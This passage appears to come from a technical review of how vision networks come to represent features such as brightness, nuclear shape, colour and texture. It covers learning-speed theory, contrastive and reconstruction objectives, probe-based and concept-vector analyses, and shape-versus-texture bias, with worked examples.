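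Training suppressed the second property by a roughly constant amount when it was only moderately correlated with the label. The second property gained slightly only when it matched the label's property with a probability of 0.9.

Readability before training thus predicts which feature a network favors when any of several would be enough for the task. This doesn't prove that the architecture causes the preference, because features readable at the start are also quicker to learn. The order also differs from that in cell images, where probes recovered texture better than shape. But the Trifeature shapes differ from one another much more than nuclei do, and the textures are not the co-occurrence measurements that CellProfiler computes.

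Untrained networks also provide a baseline for stability. Using RSA, Hermann and Lampinen found a similarity of 0.62 between two untrained networks, 0.62 between two trained on shape, and 0.41 between two trained on texture. Two networks can therefore arrange pictures similarly without any training, and training on a harder feature can make them less alike.

Related evidence comes from music. In *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with three convolutional layers on spectrograms, pictures of how the energy at each pitch changes over time. The tasks included identifying an instrument's family and a symphony's composer. The researchers used CKA to compare each layer with expert-defined sound features, such as the average power at each frequency and the time a sound takes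 to fade.

The earlier layers were highly similar to the expert-defined features, even in untrained networks. Training made the last convolutional layer less similar to these features while improving accuracy.

Part of this agreement probably comes from the network's architecture, because the expert-defined features are averages and other simple summaries of the spectrogram, and even a convolutional layer with random weights computes local weighted sums of it. Mean brightness is a similarly simple summary of an image, but nuclear length isn't, so we can't assume that the result holds for shape features.

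Unlike Hermann and Lampinen's networks, the music networks showed no sign that training suppressed irrelevant features. A network trained to recognise instruments was as useful for predicting pitch and volume as networks trained for those tasks. This may be because the networks were shallow, with fewer layers in which information could be lost.

### How variance sets the speed of learning

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error. We can calculate the speed exactly for a network with a single linear layer, squared error and uncorrelated features. For a feature with variance $v$, the weight after training for a time $s$ is

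$$w(s)=w^*+\left(w(0)-w^*\right)e^{-vs},$$

where $w(0)$ is the random starting weight, $w^*$ is the final weight and $s$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) gives the same solution for a whole table of weights. The fraction of the distance covered is

$$1-e^{-vs}.$$

This is the continuous version of the factor $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t$ in the formula for the first layer.

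In the earlier example, brightness has a variance of 10 and the length of the nucleus has a variance of 1. At $s=0.3$, the network has learned 95% of brightness but only 26% of length. The remaining 5% of brightness and 74% of length still depend on the random starting weights.

Suppose the starting weights vary around zero and are typically as large as the final ones. The part that two seeds share then makes up $0.95^2/(0.95^2+0.05^2)$, or 99.7%, of the mean squared weight for brightness. For length, the same calculation gives 11%. Short runs therefore agree about brightness but hardly at all about length. With ten times as much training, the weight for length also moves 95% of the way to its final value, and the two runs agree about both features.

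Here, "learned" means only that a feature's weight is close to its final value. The labels determine that value, and the feature's variance determines how quickly the weight approaches it. If brightness doesn't help to predict the label, for example, its final weight is zero, and the network quickly learns to ignore it.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that linear networks with many layers behave in the same way if the layers are wide enough. The learning speed depends on the principal components of the images, not on the labels.

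Other analyses conclude instead that a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights learns components of the images faster the more strongly they are associated with the labels. Hacohen and Weinshall point out that some of these analyses assume that all components have the same variance, which hides the influence of the images themselves. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), it is unclear whether a network still learns features one after another when learning one affects the others.

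Hacohen and Weinshall tested their theory on ordinary nonlinear networks by whitening the images, which gave every component the same variance. Different networks normally learn to classify images in a similar order. Whitening weakened this similarity but did not eliminate it, so variance is only one of its causes.

### Do networks learn simple images first?

Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, looked for other causes in the images. They trained five networks at a time. After each pass through the data, they divided the number of images that all five classified correctly by the number that at least one did. If each network were right on 80% of the images and their errors were unrelated, this share would be about 33%. The networks agreed more often than unrelated errors would produce, including when their architectures differed.

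They also found agreement with random labels, although it grew more slowly. This contradicts an earlier study by Hacohen and others, which found none.

The researchers then calculated simple descriptors of the images that the networks had learned at each point, such as entropy (how varied the brightness is within small windows), the number of distinct regions, and the number of frequencies needed to reconstruct the picture. On Pascal, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the networks first learned images with low entropy, few regions and large objects. On ImageNet and on KTH-TIPS2b, a collection of textures, they first learned images with higher entropy and more regions. A rule such as "simple images first" therefore doesn't hold across datasets.

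Some of the reported correlations are high, such as 0.88 for entropy on Pascal, but their size means little because each one compares two curves over the course of training. As the networks learn more images, the average entropy of the learned images must approach the dataset average, so even a slight initial preference can produce a strong correlation. The sign is more informative because it shows which kind of image the networks learned first.

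Networks could learn images in the same order but features in different orders. For example, two networks might both recognise a photograph of a banana early, one from its colour and the other from its outline.

### Equally useful features, unequal shares

A feature that is easy to learn can dominate a network's representation long after the network has learned harder ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks eventually computed both perfectly on new lists, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the layer before the output.

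To separate ease from order, the researchers trained some networks on the hard property first. This narrowed the gap without closing it.

Because the hard property can be computed in many ways, they then counted all the variance related to its four entries, rather than only the variance related to the final answer. With this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard property first, but remained large in those that had learned both properties at the same time. Learning order and the number of possible solutions together seem to explain the gap.

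How common a feature was also mattered. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

Another reason hard features are less stable is that networks can compute them in several ways. *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”* gives an example with two inputs, A and B, and a network that must detect when exactly one of them is on. The network could use one unit for "both are on" and another for "at least one is on", or one unit for "only A" and another for "only B". The distances between the four possible input combinations correlate at −0.8 across the two solutions, so RSA would rate two equally accurate networks as near opposites.

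Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to simultaneously name the colour, texture and shape of objects in images. Colour took up the largest share of the variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape took up the largest share in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. Both types learned colour fastest and shape slowest, so learning order alone can't explain the difference, and the architecture must matter.

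The effect of architecture also depended on the images. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both types of network. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the extra objects and using only two classes per property may both have contributed to the change.

These shares are the same kind of measurement as Aubry and Russell's. In the experiment with zeros and ones, both properties were perfectly readable, so a researcher using probes would call both stable, but CKA would mostly reflect the easy property.

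### Noise and the number of training images

Two fully trained networks can still disagree if they learned from different, noisy examples. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculated the size of this effect for a linear network with two layers. The training targets are a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio $q$ is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. If $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per input dimension, the correlation between what two networks learn is

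$$\rho = \begin{cases}\dfrac{q}{q+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{if } \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha q}{q+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if } \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

| Examples per input dimension | Correlation if $q=1$ | Correlation if $q=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Adding examples can lower the correlation, although reducing noise always raises it. The correlation falls to zero when there are exactly enough examples to determine the weights, because only one set of weights then fits the data, noise included, even if those weights are large.

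Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in convolutional networks. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the less the two representations agreed on which images were neighbours. Agreement also dipped near the point where the network could only just fit its training images, and higher accuracy did not always go with higher agreement.

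All the inputs in the linear model have the same variance, so the formula doesn't say which features will be unstable. But the underlying calculation does. With $n$ training images and uncorrelated features, the noise in the weight of a feature with variance $v$ is inversely proportional to $nv$, and the correlation between two networks for that feature is

$$\frac{q}{q+\frac{1}{nv}}.$$

With $q=0.01$ and 100 images, this is 0.91 for brightness ($v=10$) and 0.50 for length ($v=1$). Training longer would not raise either value, because both networks have already finished learning. With 1,000 images, length would also reach 0.91.

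### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose that a feature such as nuclear length is readable in some training runs and not in others. Taken on their own, the explanations predict different effects from the same change:

| Change | Image statistics | Architecture | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the feature's variance in the images | More stable | No change | More stable, mainly in short runs |
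| Train for longer | No change | No change | More stable |
| Learn all features at the same speed | No change | No change | More stable |
| Change the type of layers | No change | Stability changes | Changes only if the order does |

Researchers have made most of these changes, but not to measure how stable a named descriptor is. Chowers and Weiss changed the variance of components and measured the first layer's filters. Hacohen and Weinshall made the components' variance equal and measured the order in which networks learned images. Lampinen and colleagues compared types of layers, but reported shares of variance rather than stability.

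*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) provides the closest test of learning speed. Muon is a training method that adjusts each step so that strong and weak directions in the weights change at the same rate. In the paper's theory for linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns all of them at once.

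Researchers trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, using either gradient descent or Muon. Each training image also contained a single bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. In tests with the pixel in the wrong place, the network trained by gradient descent more often answered according to the digit, and the one trained with Muon more often answered according to the pixel. The images, labels and architecture were identical, so none of these can explain the difference.

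Image statistics still affected which training method did better. Gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when the pixel was bright. A brighter pixel is a stronger feature, so gradient descent learns it sooner. This supports an explanation in which the images determine how strong each feature is and the training method determines how much that strength matters. But the experiment measured the network's answers rather than what a probe could read, and it didn't compare how much repeated runs varied.

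No comparable test on expert-defined features appears to exist. Researchers could run one by making the comparison of nuclear-length probes across seeds described earlier at regular intervals during training. If the probes already succeeded before training, the architecture would be the likely reason. If networks with different seeds differed early in training but later converged, the likely reason would be the order of learning. If networks trained on different sets of cells still differed at the end, but agreed when each was trained on more cells, the cause would be noise.

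## Does the training objective decide which features are kept?

The training objective can remove some features from a representation, but it does not determine whether many others are kept. Contrastive training, for example, penalises a network for encoding anything that differs between two altered copies of the same image. A feature that the objective neither requires nor penalises may be readable in one network and missing from another that gives exactly the same answers.

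### How contrastive training removes hue

Contrastive training needs no labels. The researcher makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and randomly changing its colours (colour jitter). The network learns to give the two copies similar representations, and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, write the loss for one copy as

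$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)+\sum_{k^-}\exp(q\cdot k^-/\tau)},$$

where $q$ is the output for that copy, $k^+$ is the output for the other copy, and each $k^-$ is the output for a different photograph. All outputs have length 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a cup is red in one copy of a photograph, color jitter has turned it blue in the other copy, and the only other photograph shows a red lamp. Let $\tau=0.5$.

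- If the network encodes only hue, the two cups have a similarity of 0 and the red cup and red lamp a similarity of 1. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{2})\approx2.13$.
- If it encodes only shape, the similarities are 1 and 0, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})\approx0.13$.
- If it gives every picture the same output, the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

In this case, encoding hue is worse than encoding nothing, so training reduces the influence of hue on the output.

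Some methods train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of a photograph, without comparing them with other photographs. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss of one such method, SimSiam, equals the variance of the output across altered copies if one part of the network is optimal. An output equal to $w$ times brightness then adds $w^2a$ to the loss, where $a$ is the variance in brightness that the jitter creates, and this penalty disappears only when $w=0$.

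These methods usually compute the loss after a few extra layers, called a projection head, which researchers discard after training. The head can remove hue information that the representation below it still contains. *CIPER* (2023) reports that some information about the alterations remained in the representation despite the contrastive objective.

### What other objectives penalise

A network trained by masked reconstruction receives an image with some patches hidden and predicts the missing pixels. It needs information about colour and brightness to predict them accurately.

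*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in linear networks that can be solved exactly. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, a feature has variance $v$ across the original images, and the alterations add variance $a$ to it. If the representation has room for only $k$ features, each objective keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores. The table applies the paper's scoring formulas to the earlier example of brightness and nuclear length, with jitter that adds a variance of 10 to brightness.

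| Objective | Score | Brightness ($v=10$, $a=10$) | Length ($v=1$, $a=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match two altered copies | $v/(v+a)$ | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reconstruct the original | $v/\sqrt{v+a}$ | 2.24 | 1 |

With room for one feature, matching copies keeps length and reconstruction keeps brightness. Reconstruction would drop brightness only if the jitter added a variance of more than 90. With room for both features, neither objective has to drop anything, so an alteration doesn't automatically erase the feature it changes. (Real masked networks hide patches instead of adding noise, and they aren't linear, so the formulas are only a guide.)

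Supervised training also rewards a network for giving the same answer after an image is altered, but the network may still keep an altered feature if it helps predict the label. In a linear network that predicts a label from brightness, jitter multiplies the best weight by $v/(v+a)$, which halves the weight in the example but doesn't reduce it to zero. Van Assel and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled images, a linear supervised network learns to ignore irrelevant features whatever the alterations. The two methods without labels need alterations that vary the irrelevant features enough, however many images they use.

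Image-text training, used for CLIP, matches each photograph with its caption instead of with a second copy of the photograph. This training therefore does little to make the network encode properties that captions rarely mention. A caption such as "a ripe banana" gives a clue to colour but not to the photograph's average brightness.

There is some evidence that the difference between matching and reconstruction extends to deep networks. Van Assel and colleagues degraded ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise and blur, and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations of two transformers, MAE, trained by masked reconstruction, and DINO, trained to match copies. As the damage went from mildest to most severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE and 10.5% for DINO. These results fit the idea that reconstruction keeps more irrelevant variation, but don't show which descriptors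 either network contains.

### Measured effects on orientation, colour and texture

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks keep information about orientation. They trained networks on 100 categories of ImageNet, rotated images by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the angle from the frozen representation. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. MoCo is a contrastive method, and LooC is their modification of it.

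| Training | Angle read correctly | Object named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no rotation | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo, no rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, copies rotated independently | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both copies rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC, with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation to MoCo made orientation much harder to read. In the fourth row, both copies have the same angle, so the loss doesn't penalise orientation, yet the score was nearly as low. Much of the drop may therefore come simply from training on rotated pictures rather than from pulling together copies with different angles.

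LooC adds several projection heads to one shared representation. One head must give the same output for all altered copies of a picture. Another must give different outputs for copies rotated by different angles, regardless of the other alterations, so the shared representation has to retain orientation. LooC scored about 20 points higher than MoCo trained with the same rotations.

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing an expert-defined colour descriptor. They trained SimSiam networks with increasingly strong colour jitter and estimated how much information the representations held about each image's red, green and blue histograms. With stronger jitter, the representations held less colour information, and accuracy fell on photographs of flowers and food, where colour helps to identify the category.

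Adding a second task, in which the network had to predict how two copies of an image differed in cropping and colour, preserved more colour information. It also raised accuracy on flowers from 59.19% to 72.18%, although some of that gain may have come from predicting the cropping. In a separate comparison, the added task raised a supervised network's accuracy on flowers from 76.09% to 78.22%. Supervised training with altered images can therefore also discard useful information.

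A newer test found a much smaller effect. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad et al. (2026) trained contrastive networks on 4,271 plant species and identified the species in new photographs from their nearest neighbours. Adding random conversion to greyscale lowered the score from 10.35 to 9.83. This drop is consistent with a loss of colour information, but species recognition measures that loss only indirectly.

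The evidence on texture is also indirect. Xiao and colleagues trained LooC on pictures with randomised textures, and it classified noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs with 51.3% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for ordinary MoCo. This suggests that LooC depends less on fine surface detail. But its extra head is designed to preserve texture information, and the researchers didn't measure whether texture descriptors became harder to read. Islam and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They estimated that training on repainted photographs reduced the number of texture units, but they studied supervised networks.

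*Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether alterations work mainly by removing features. It points out that if the aim were to ignore colour, researchers could convert every image to greyscale. They usually don't, because colour is useful for many later tasks. On this view, colour jitter must help for some other reason. The measurements by Lee and colleagues are compatible with this, since jitter can reduce colour information but help for a different reason.

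### Does the objective matter more than the architecture?

The experiments so far changed one part of training at a time. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) instead compares 64 existing image networks on 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images. For each dataset, it uses linear CKA to score the similarity of every pair of networks, which gives 2,016 scores. It then correlates these scores between each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that networks that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the scores are lower there.

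The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. The researchers then repeated the calculation for groups of networks:

- **Objective** made the largest difference. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels or captions. They were least consistent between supervised and image-text networks.
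- **Model size** mattered less. Similarities were somewhat more consistent between networks of the same size category than between small and very large ones.
- **Architecture** made little difference. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, with slightly lower values for comparisons between the two types.

On individual datasets, the image-text networks were the most similar to one another, but their similarities were less consistent across datasets than those of the self-supervised networks.

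The word "drives" in the title is too strong for this design, because the researchers didn't train otherwise identical networks on different objectives. Only image-text networks had learned from the largest image collections, and every network trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. For self-supervised networks, the researchers also usually took representations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the output.

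The result suggests that a comparison made on photographs may not carry over to cells, especially for supervised and image-text networks. It doesn't show which descriptors an objective preserves, either.

Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of networks that were accurate on ImageNet but had dissimilar representations, so performing well on a varied set of photographs evidently doesn't require one particular representation.

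### Same predictions, different representations

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, works out what predictions alone can tell us about a representation. Split a network into a part $h$, which turns the image $x$ into a representation, and an output part $c$, which turns the representation into a prediction:

$$f(x)=c(h(x)).$$

The fiber of $f$ is the set of all allowed pairs $(h,c)$ that give the same predictions as $f$. According to the criterion, we can infer a property of the representation from the predictions only if every pair in the fiber has it or every pair lacks it. If two pairs in the fiber differ in the property, no test of the predictions can show which one we have.

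The simplest way to build such a pair is to add a colour histogram $q(x)$ to the representation and give it zero weight in the output:

$$h^q(x)=(h(x),q(x)),\qquad c^q(u,v)=c(u).$$

The new output part does not use $v$, so $c^q(h^q(x))=c(h(x))$ for every image. Accuracy and loss do not change, but a linear probe can now recover the histogram perfectly.

The representation's sensitivity to alterations changes as well. Sevetlidis measures it as the average of

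$$\frac{\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. Suppose a representation has one unit with value 4, and we add a redness unit with value 3 and zero output weight. The length of the representation rises from 4 to 5. If colour jitter changes redness from 3 to 1 and leaves the first unit alone, sensitivity to jitter rises from 0 to $2/5=0.4$. If cropping changes the first unit from 4 to 3 and leaves redness alone, sensitivity to cropping falls from $1/4=0.25$ to $1/5=0.20$, because the same change is now smaller relative to the whole.

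The measurements on real images show both effects. Sevetlidis added either a colour histogram or a histogram of edge directions to the 512 units of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two sets of small photographs. The table gives the change in sensitivity.

| Alteration | Colour, CIFAR-10 | Colour, STL-10 | Edges, CIFAR-10 | Edges, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | +0.1349 | +0.1542 | +0.0047 | +0.0016 |
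| Crop and resize | −0.0044 | −0.0064 | +0.0010 | +0.0043 |
| Horizontal flip | −0.0059 | −0.0046 | +0.0461 | +0.0629 |
| Rotation | −0.0374 | −0.0253 | +0.0238 | +0.0420 |

The colour histogram made the representations much more sensitive to jitter and very slightly less sensitive to cropping. Flipping a picture doesn't change its colours, so the small drop in the flipping row comes entirely from the longer representation. None of the classifiers' predictions changed, so their accuracy stayed at 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on STL-10.

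This mathematical demonstration shows that the prediction loss wouldn't remove such a histogram, because a unit with zero output weight has no effect on the loss. Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily produce one, however. The argument also applies to contrastive training with a projection head, because the head can give zero weight to hue. It fails if the output part always gives different outputs for different representations, because predictions that stay the same under jitter then imply that the representation does too.

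Trained networks contain information that their task doesn't require. Sevetlidis trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of faces, then used linear probes to predict 39 other attributes, such as hats and glasses. Before he added anything to the representation, the probes' average area under the ROC curve was about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this information may have come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, and some attributes may be correlated with smiling.

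Sevetlidis also compared objectives more directly, using the Waterbirds dataset. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background shows either water or land. All the networks had the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining, with ten seeds per objective. He chose versions that performed similarly on the bird task.

| Objective | Bird accuracy | Background read by a probe |
|---|---|---|
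| Ordinary supervised training | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Supervised, with a narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% |
| Supervised, with a noisy bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| Supervised, with a penalty for changing under alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Supervised contrastive training | 88.8% | 89.3% |

With architecture and pretraining held fixed, the training objective had a modest effect on how easily the background could be read from the representation. Only the bottlenecks made it harder to read. Penalizing representations for changing when the image was altered did not, presumably because the alterations never replaced water with land.

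### Why is shape hard to read in cell images?

Treis and colleagues do not establish whether the architecture, the pretraining images or the contrastive objective explains why their probes predict brightness and texture better than shape. Their training details make some versions of these explanations less likely.

Altering the training images doesn't explain well why probes read brightness more easily than area and roundness. Treis and colleagues flipped and rotated the cells and changed brightness and contrast by up to 10%, but didn't crop or rescale them during training. Rotation leaves area and roundness unchanged, while the brightness changes should make brightness harder to read, so the opposite result would be expected. The brightness changes were probably too small to matter. If cells differ in brightness with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, a uniformly distributed change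 of up to 10% gives a score of $v/(v+a)\approx0.96$ in the linear theory.

Matching cells to treatments is a better candidate. The objective pulls every cell towards a description of its treatment, so two cells with the same treatment act much like two altered copies of one image. If $v$ is a feature's variance between treatments and $a$ is its variance among cells with the same treatment, then $v/(v+a)$ is the share of its variance that lies between treatments. If this share were 30% for a texture measurement and 5% for nuclear length, the objective would favour texture, even if the network could measure length well. Treis and colleagues similarly suggest that shape may not distinguish treatments at the level of single cells.

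Pretraining on fluorescence images can't fully explain the ranking, because DINOv3 was pretrained on ordinary photographs and showed the same ranking. Architecture could still explain it, since all three networks are vision transformers. But they also went through the same final training, so comparing them can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the final training objective.

The fiber criterion adds a further difficulty, because two networks could group treatments equally well while only one of them contained nuclear length in a readable form. Grouping scores therefore can't show whether the objective decides which features are kept, and neither can a single training run. If length were readable with some random seeds but not others, the objective probably wouldn't determine whether it is kept. If it were unreadable with every seed, something in the training, architecture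 or processing would be systematically making it unreadable.

An easy first step would be to fit the same probes before and after the final training, and before and after the projection head, which reduces each cell's representation from between 384 and 1,536 numbers to 128. If the probes could recover shape before the head but not after it, the head would have discarded shape information that the network had represented.

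Separating the three explanations fully would require training networks from random starting weights in every combination of:

- two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer;
- two sets of training images, photographs and cells;
- three objectives, namely matching images to labels (object names or treatments), matching altered copies, and masked reconstruction.

Ten seeds for each of the 12 combinations would give 120 networks. Researchers would train them long enough for slowly learned features to appear, then fit a probe for each descriptor to the same individual cells. Untrained networks would serve as a baseline.

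The objective would be responsible if changing it made shape readable regardless of architecture and images, while the architecture would be responsible if shape became readable only in convolutional networks. The causes could also combine, for example if treatment matching suppressed shape only in transformers, so the design needs every combination of objective, architecture and images.

A useful check would be to add random rescaling when training the networks that match altered copies. This should make area harder to read but leave roundness largely unaffected, because enlarging a cell changes its area but not its shape. If area stayed just as readable, the projection head might be removing the information about area instead, which probes on the head's output could test.

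## Does agreement mean that the network uses the feature?

Agreement between a descriptor and a representation doesn't show that the network uses the descriptor, that is, that changing the descriptor in the representation would change the output. Neither a linear probe nor its score involves the network's output. For example, Sevetlidis added colour histograms to classifiers but gave them zero output weight, so the histograms were readable but unused.

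A network can also use a feature that a linear probe can't read. Let $\varepsilon$ be how elongated a nucleus is and $\theta$ the angle at which it lies, and suppose that two units have the values

$$u_1=\varepsilon\cos2\theta,\qquad u_2=\varepsilon\sin2\theta.$$

If nuclei are equally likely to lie at any angle, the units $u_1$ and $u_2$ both average zero at every level of elongation $\varepsilon$, so a linear probe for $\varepsilon$ has an $R^2$ of 0. But the next layer can easily compute $|u_1|+|u_2|$, which always lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1.41\varepsilon$, and the network's output could depend on that sum alone.

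*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system uses a feature at every step while storing it in a form designed to hide it from simple read-outs. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows only that such a system is possible, not that trained networks resemble one.

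### From a probe to the output

*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) presents a method that links a probe to the network's output. The method extends TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which compares images that show a concept with random images. Nuclear area has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent", so the new method uses regression instead.

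Their network, a ResNet101 pretrained on ImageNet, learned from more than 40,000 patches of lymph-node tissue to estimate the probability $f$ that a patch contained tumour. It classified 92.4% of the validation patches correctly. The researchers also took 300 patches of breast tissue with outlined nuclei and computed six descriptors for each patch, averaged over its nuclei:

- area;
- eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and rises towards 1 as the nucleus gets longer and thinner;
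- the Euler coefficient, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes;
- three texture measurements from the co-occurrence matrix, namely contrast, correlation (how well a pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's) and angular second moment (high when a few pairs of grey levels dominate).

For each descriptor, they fitted a linear regression

$$c_j = v\cdot\Phi(x_j),$$

where $\Phi(x_j)$ is the representation of patch $j$ at a chosen layer and $c_j$ is the descriptor's value. The vector $v$ is the regression concept vector, and it points in the direction in which the descriptor rises fastest. They then took 300 patches from the tumour dataset and calculated how quickly the output changes along this direction:

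$$S_i=\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}\cdot v.$$

Suppose a layer has two units and $v=(0.6, 0.8)$ points towards larger nuclei. If the tumour probability rises by 0.2 when the first unit's value increases by 1, and falls by 0.1 when the second's does, then $S=0.2\times0.6-0.1\times0.8=0.04$, so a small step towards larger nuclei raises the tumour probability. If the probability instead fell by 0.15 for the second unit, $S$ would be 0. The $R^2$ of the regression would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on $f$.

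To summarise the sensitivities of all the patches, Graziani and colleagues defined

$$Br = R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_i$. They divided the results by the largest absolute value, so the scores run from −1 to 1. TCAV's own score is simply the share of patches with a positive $S_i$.

Texture had the clearest effect. Higher contrast moved the output towards tumour, with a positive $S_i$ for 75% of patches and a $Br$ of 0.25. Higher correlation moved it towards normal tissue, with a positive $S_i$ for only 10% of patches and a $Br$ of −1. Over 30 repetitions, $Br$ differed significantly from zero for contrast, correlation, area and angular second moment, but not for eccentricity ($p=0.30$) or the Euler coefficient ($p=1.0$).

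The regressions for eccentricity and the Euler coefficient, two measures of form, also fitted poorly in the early layers, where area and the other three descriptors were already readable. The single shape score of Treis and colleagues can't show this difference between size and form. If Cell Painting networks behave similarly, their low shape scores may mostly reflect form rather than size. One network and 300 patches are weak evidence for this, though, and the regression for eccentricity may have fitted poorly only because average eccentricity varies little between patches.

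$Br$ doesn't measure how strongly the output depends on a descriptor. Multiplying every $S_i$ by ten leaves $\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$ unchanged, so $Br$ can be high for a feature whose effect is tiny but consistent. The sensitivities are also misleading when the output is close to 0 or 1. With a logistic output, they are proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A feature that pushes the output close to 0 or 1 can therefore have a very small $S_i$. Differentiating the input to the logistic function instead of its output avoids this.

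Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose a network represents only how dark the nuclei are, its output rises with darkness, and darkness correlates at 0.6 with area. The regression for area finds the darkness direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.36, and $S_i$ is positive for every patch. The network appears to use area, although changing area alone would have no effect on the output. Fitting the vector to the part of area that darkness doesn't predict would reveal this mistake, because $R^2$ would be zero.

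### When shape and texture conflict

The best-known dispute about which features networks use is whether they recognise objects by texture or shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started it with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, in 16 categories, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures.

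They then had people and networks name each image. Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the image's shape, among those that matched either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other convolutional networks. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, so the architecture doesn't prevent a network from using shape.

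A network with a low shape bias can still represent shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) fitted linear classifiers to frozen networks to predict the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images. The table compares these classifiers with the networks' own classifications. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is about 6%.

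| Network | Shape: network's answer | Shape: linear classifier | Texture: network's answer | Texture: linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 77.9% | 41.8% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 66.2% | 48.4% | 80.9% |

Shape in AlexNet is a clear example of a feature that can be read from a network but has little influence on its answer. Shape was easier to read than texture, yet the network named the texture more than twice as often as the shape. Part of the gap between the classifiers and the networks may exist because the classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks weren't. That difference in training can't explain why the networks' errors favoured texture so heavily.

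Hermann and colleagues also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without repainting the training photographs. They cropped the photographs less severely, added colour changes, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

### Removing one feature at a time

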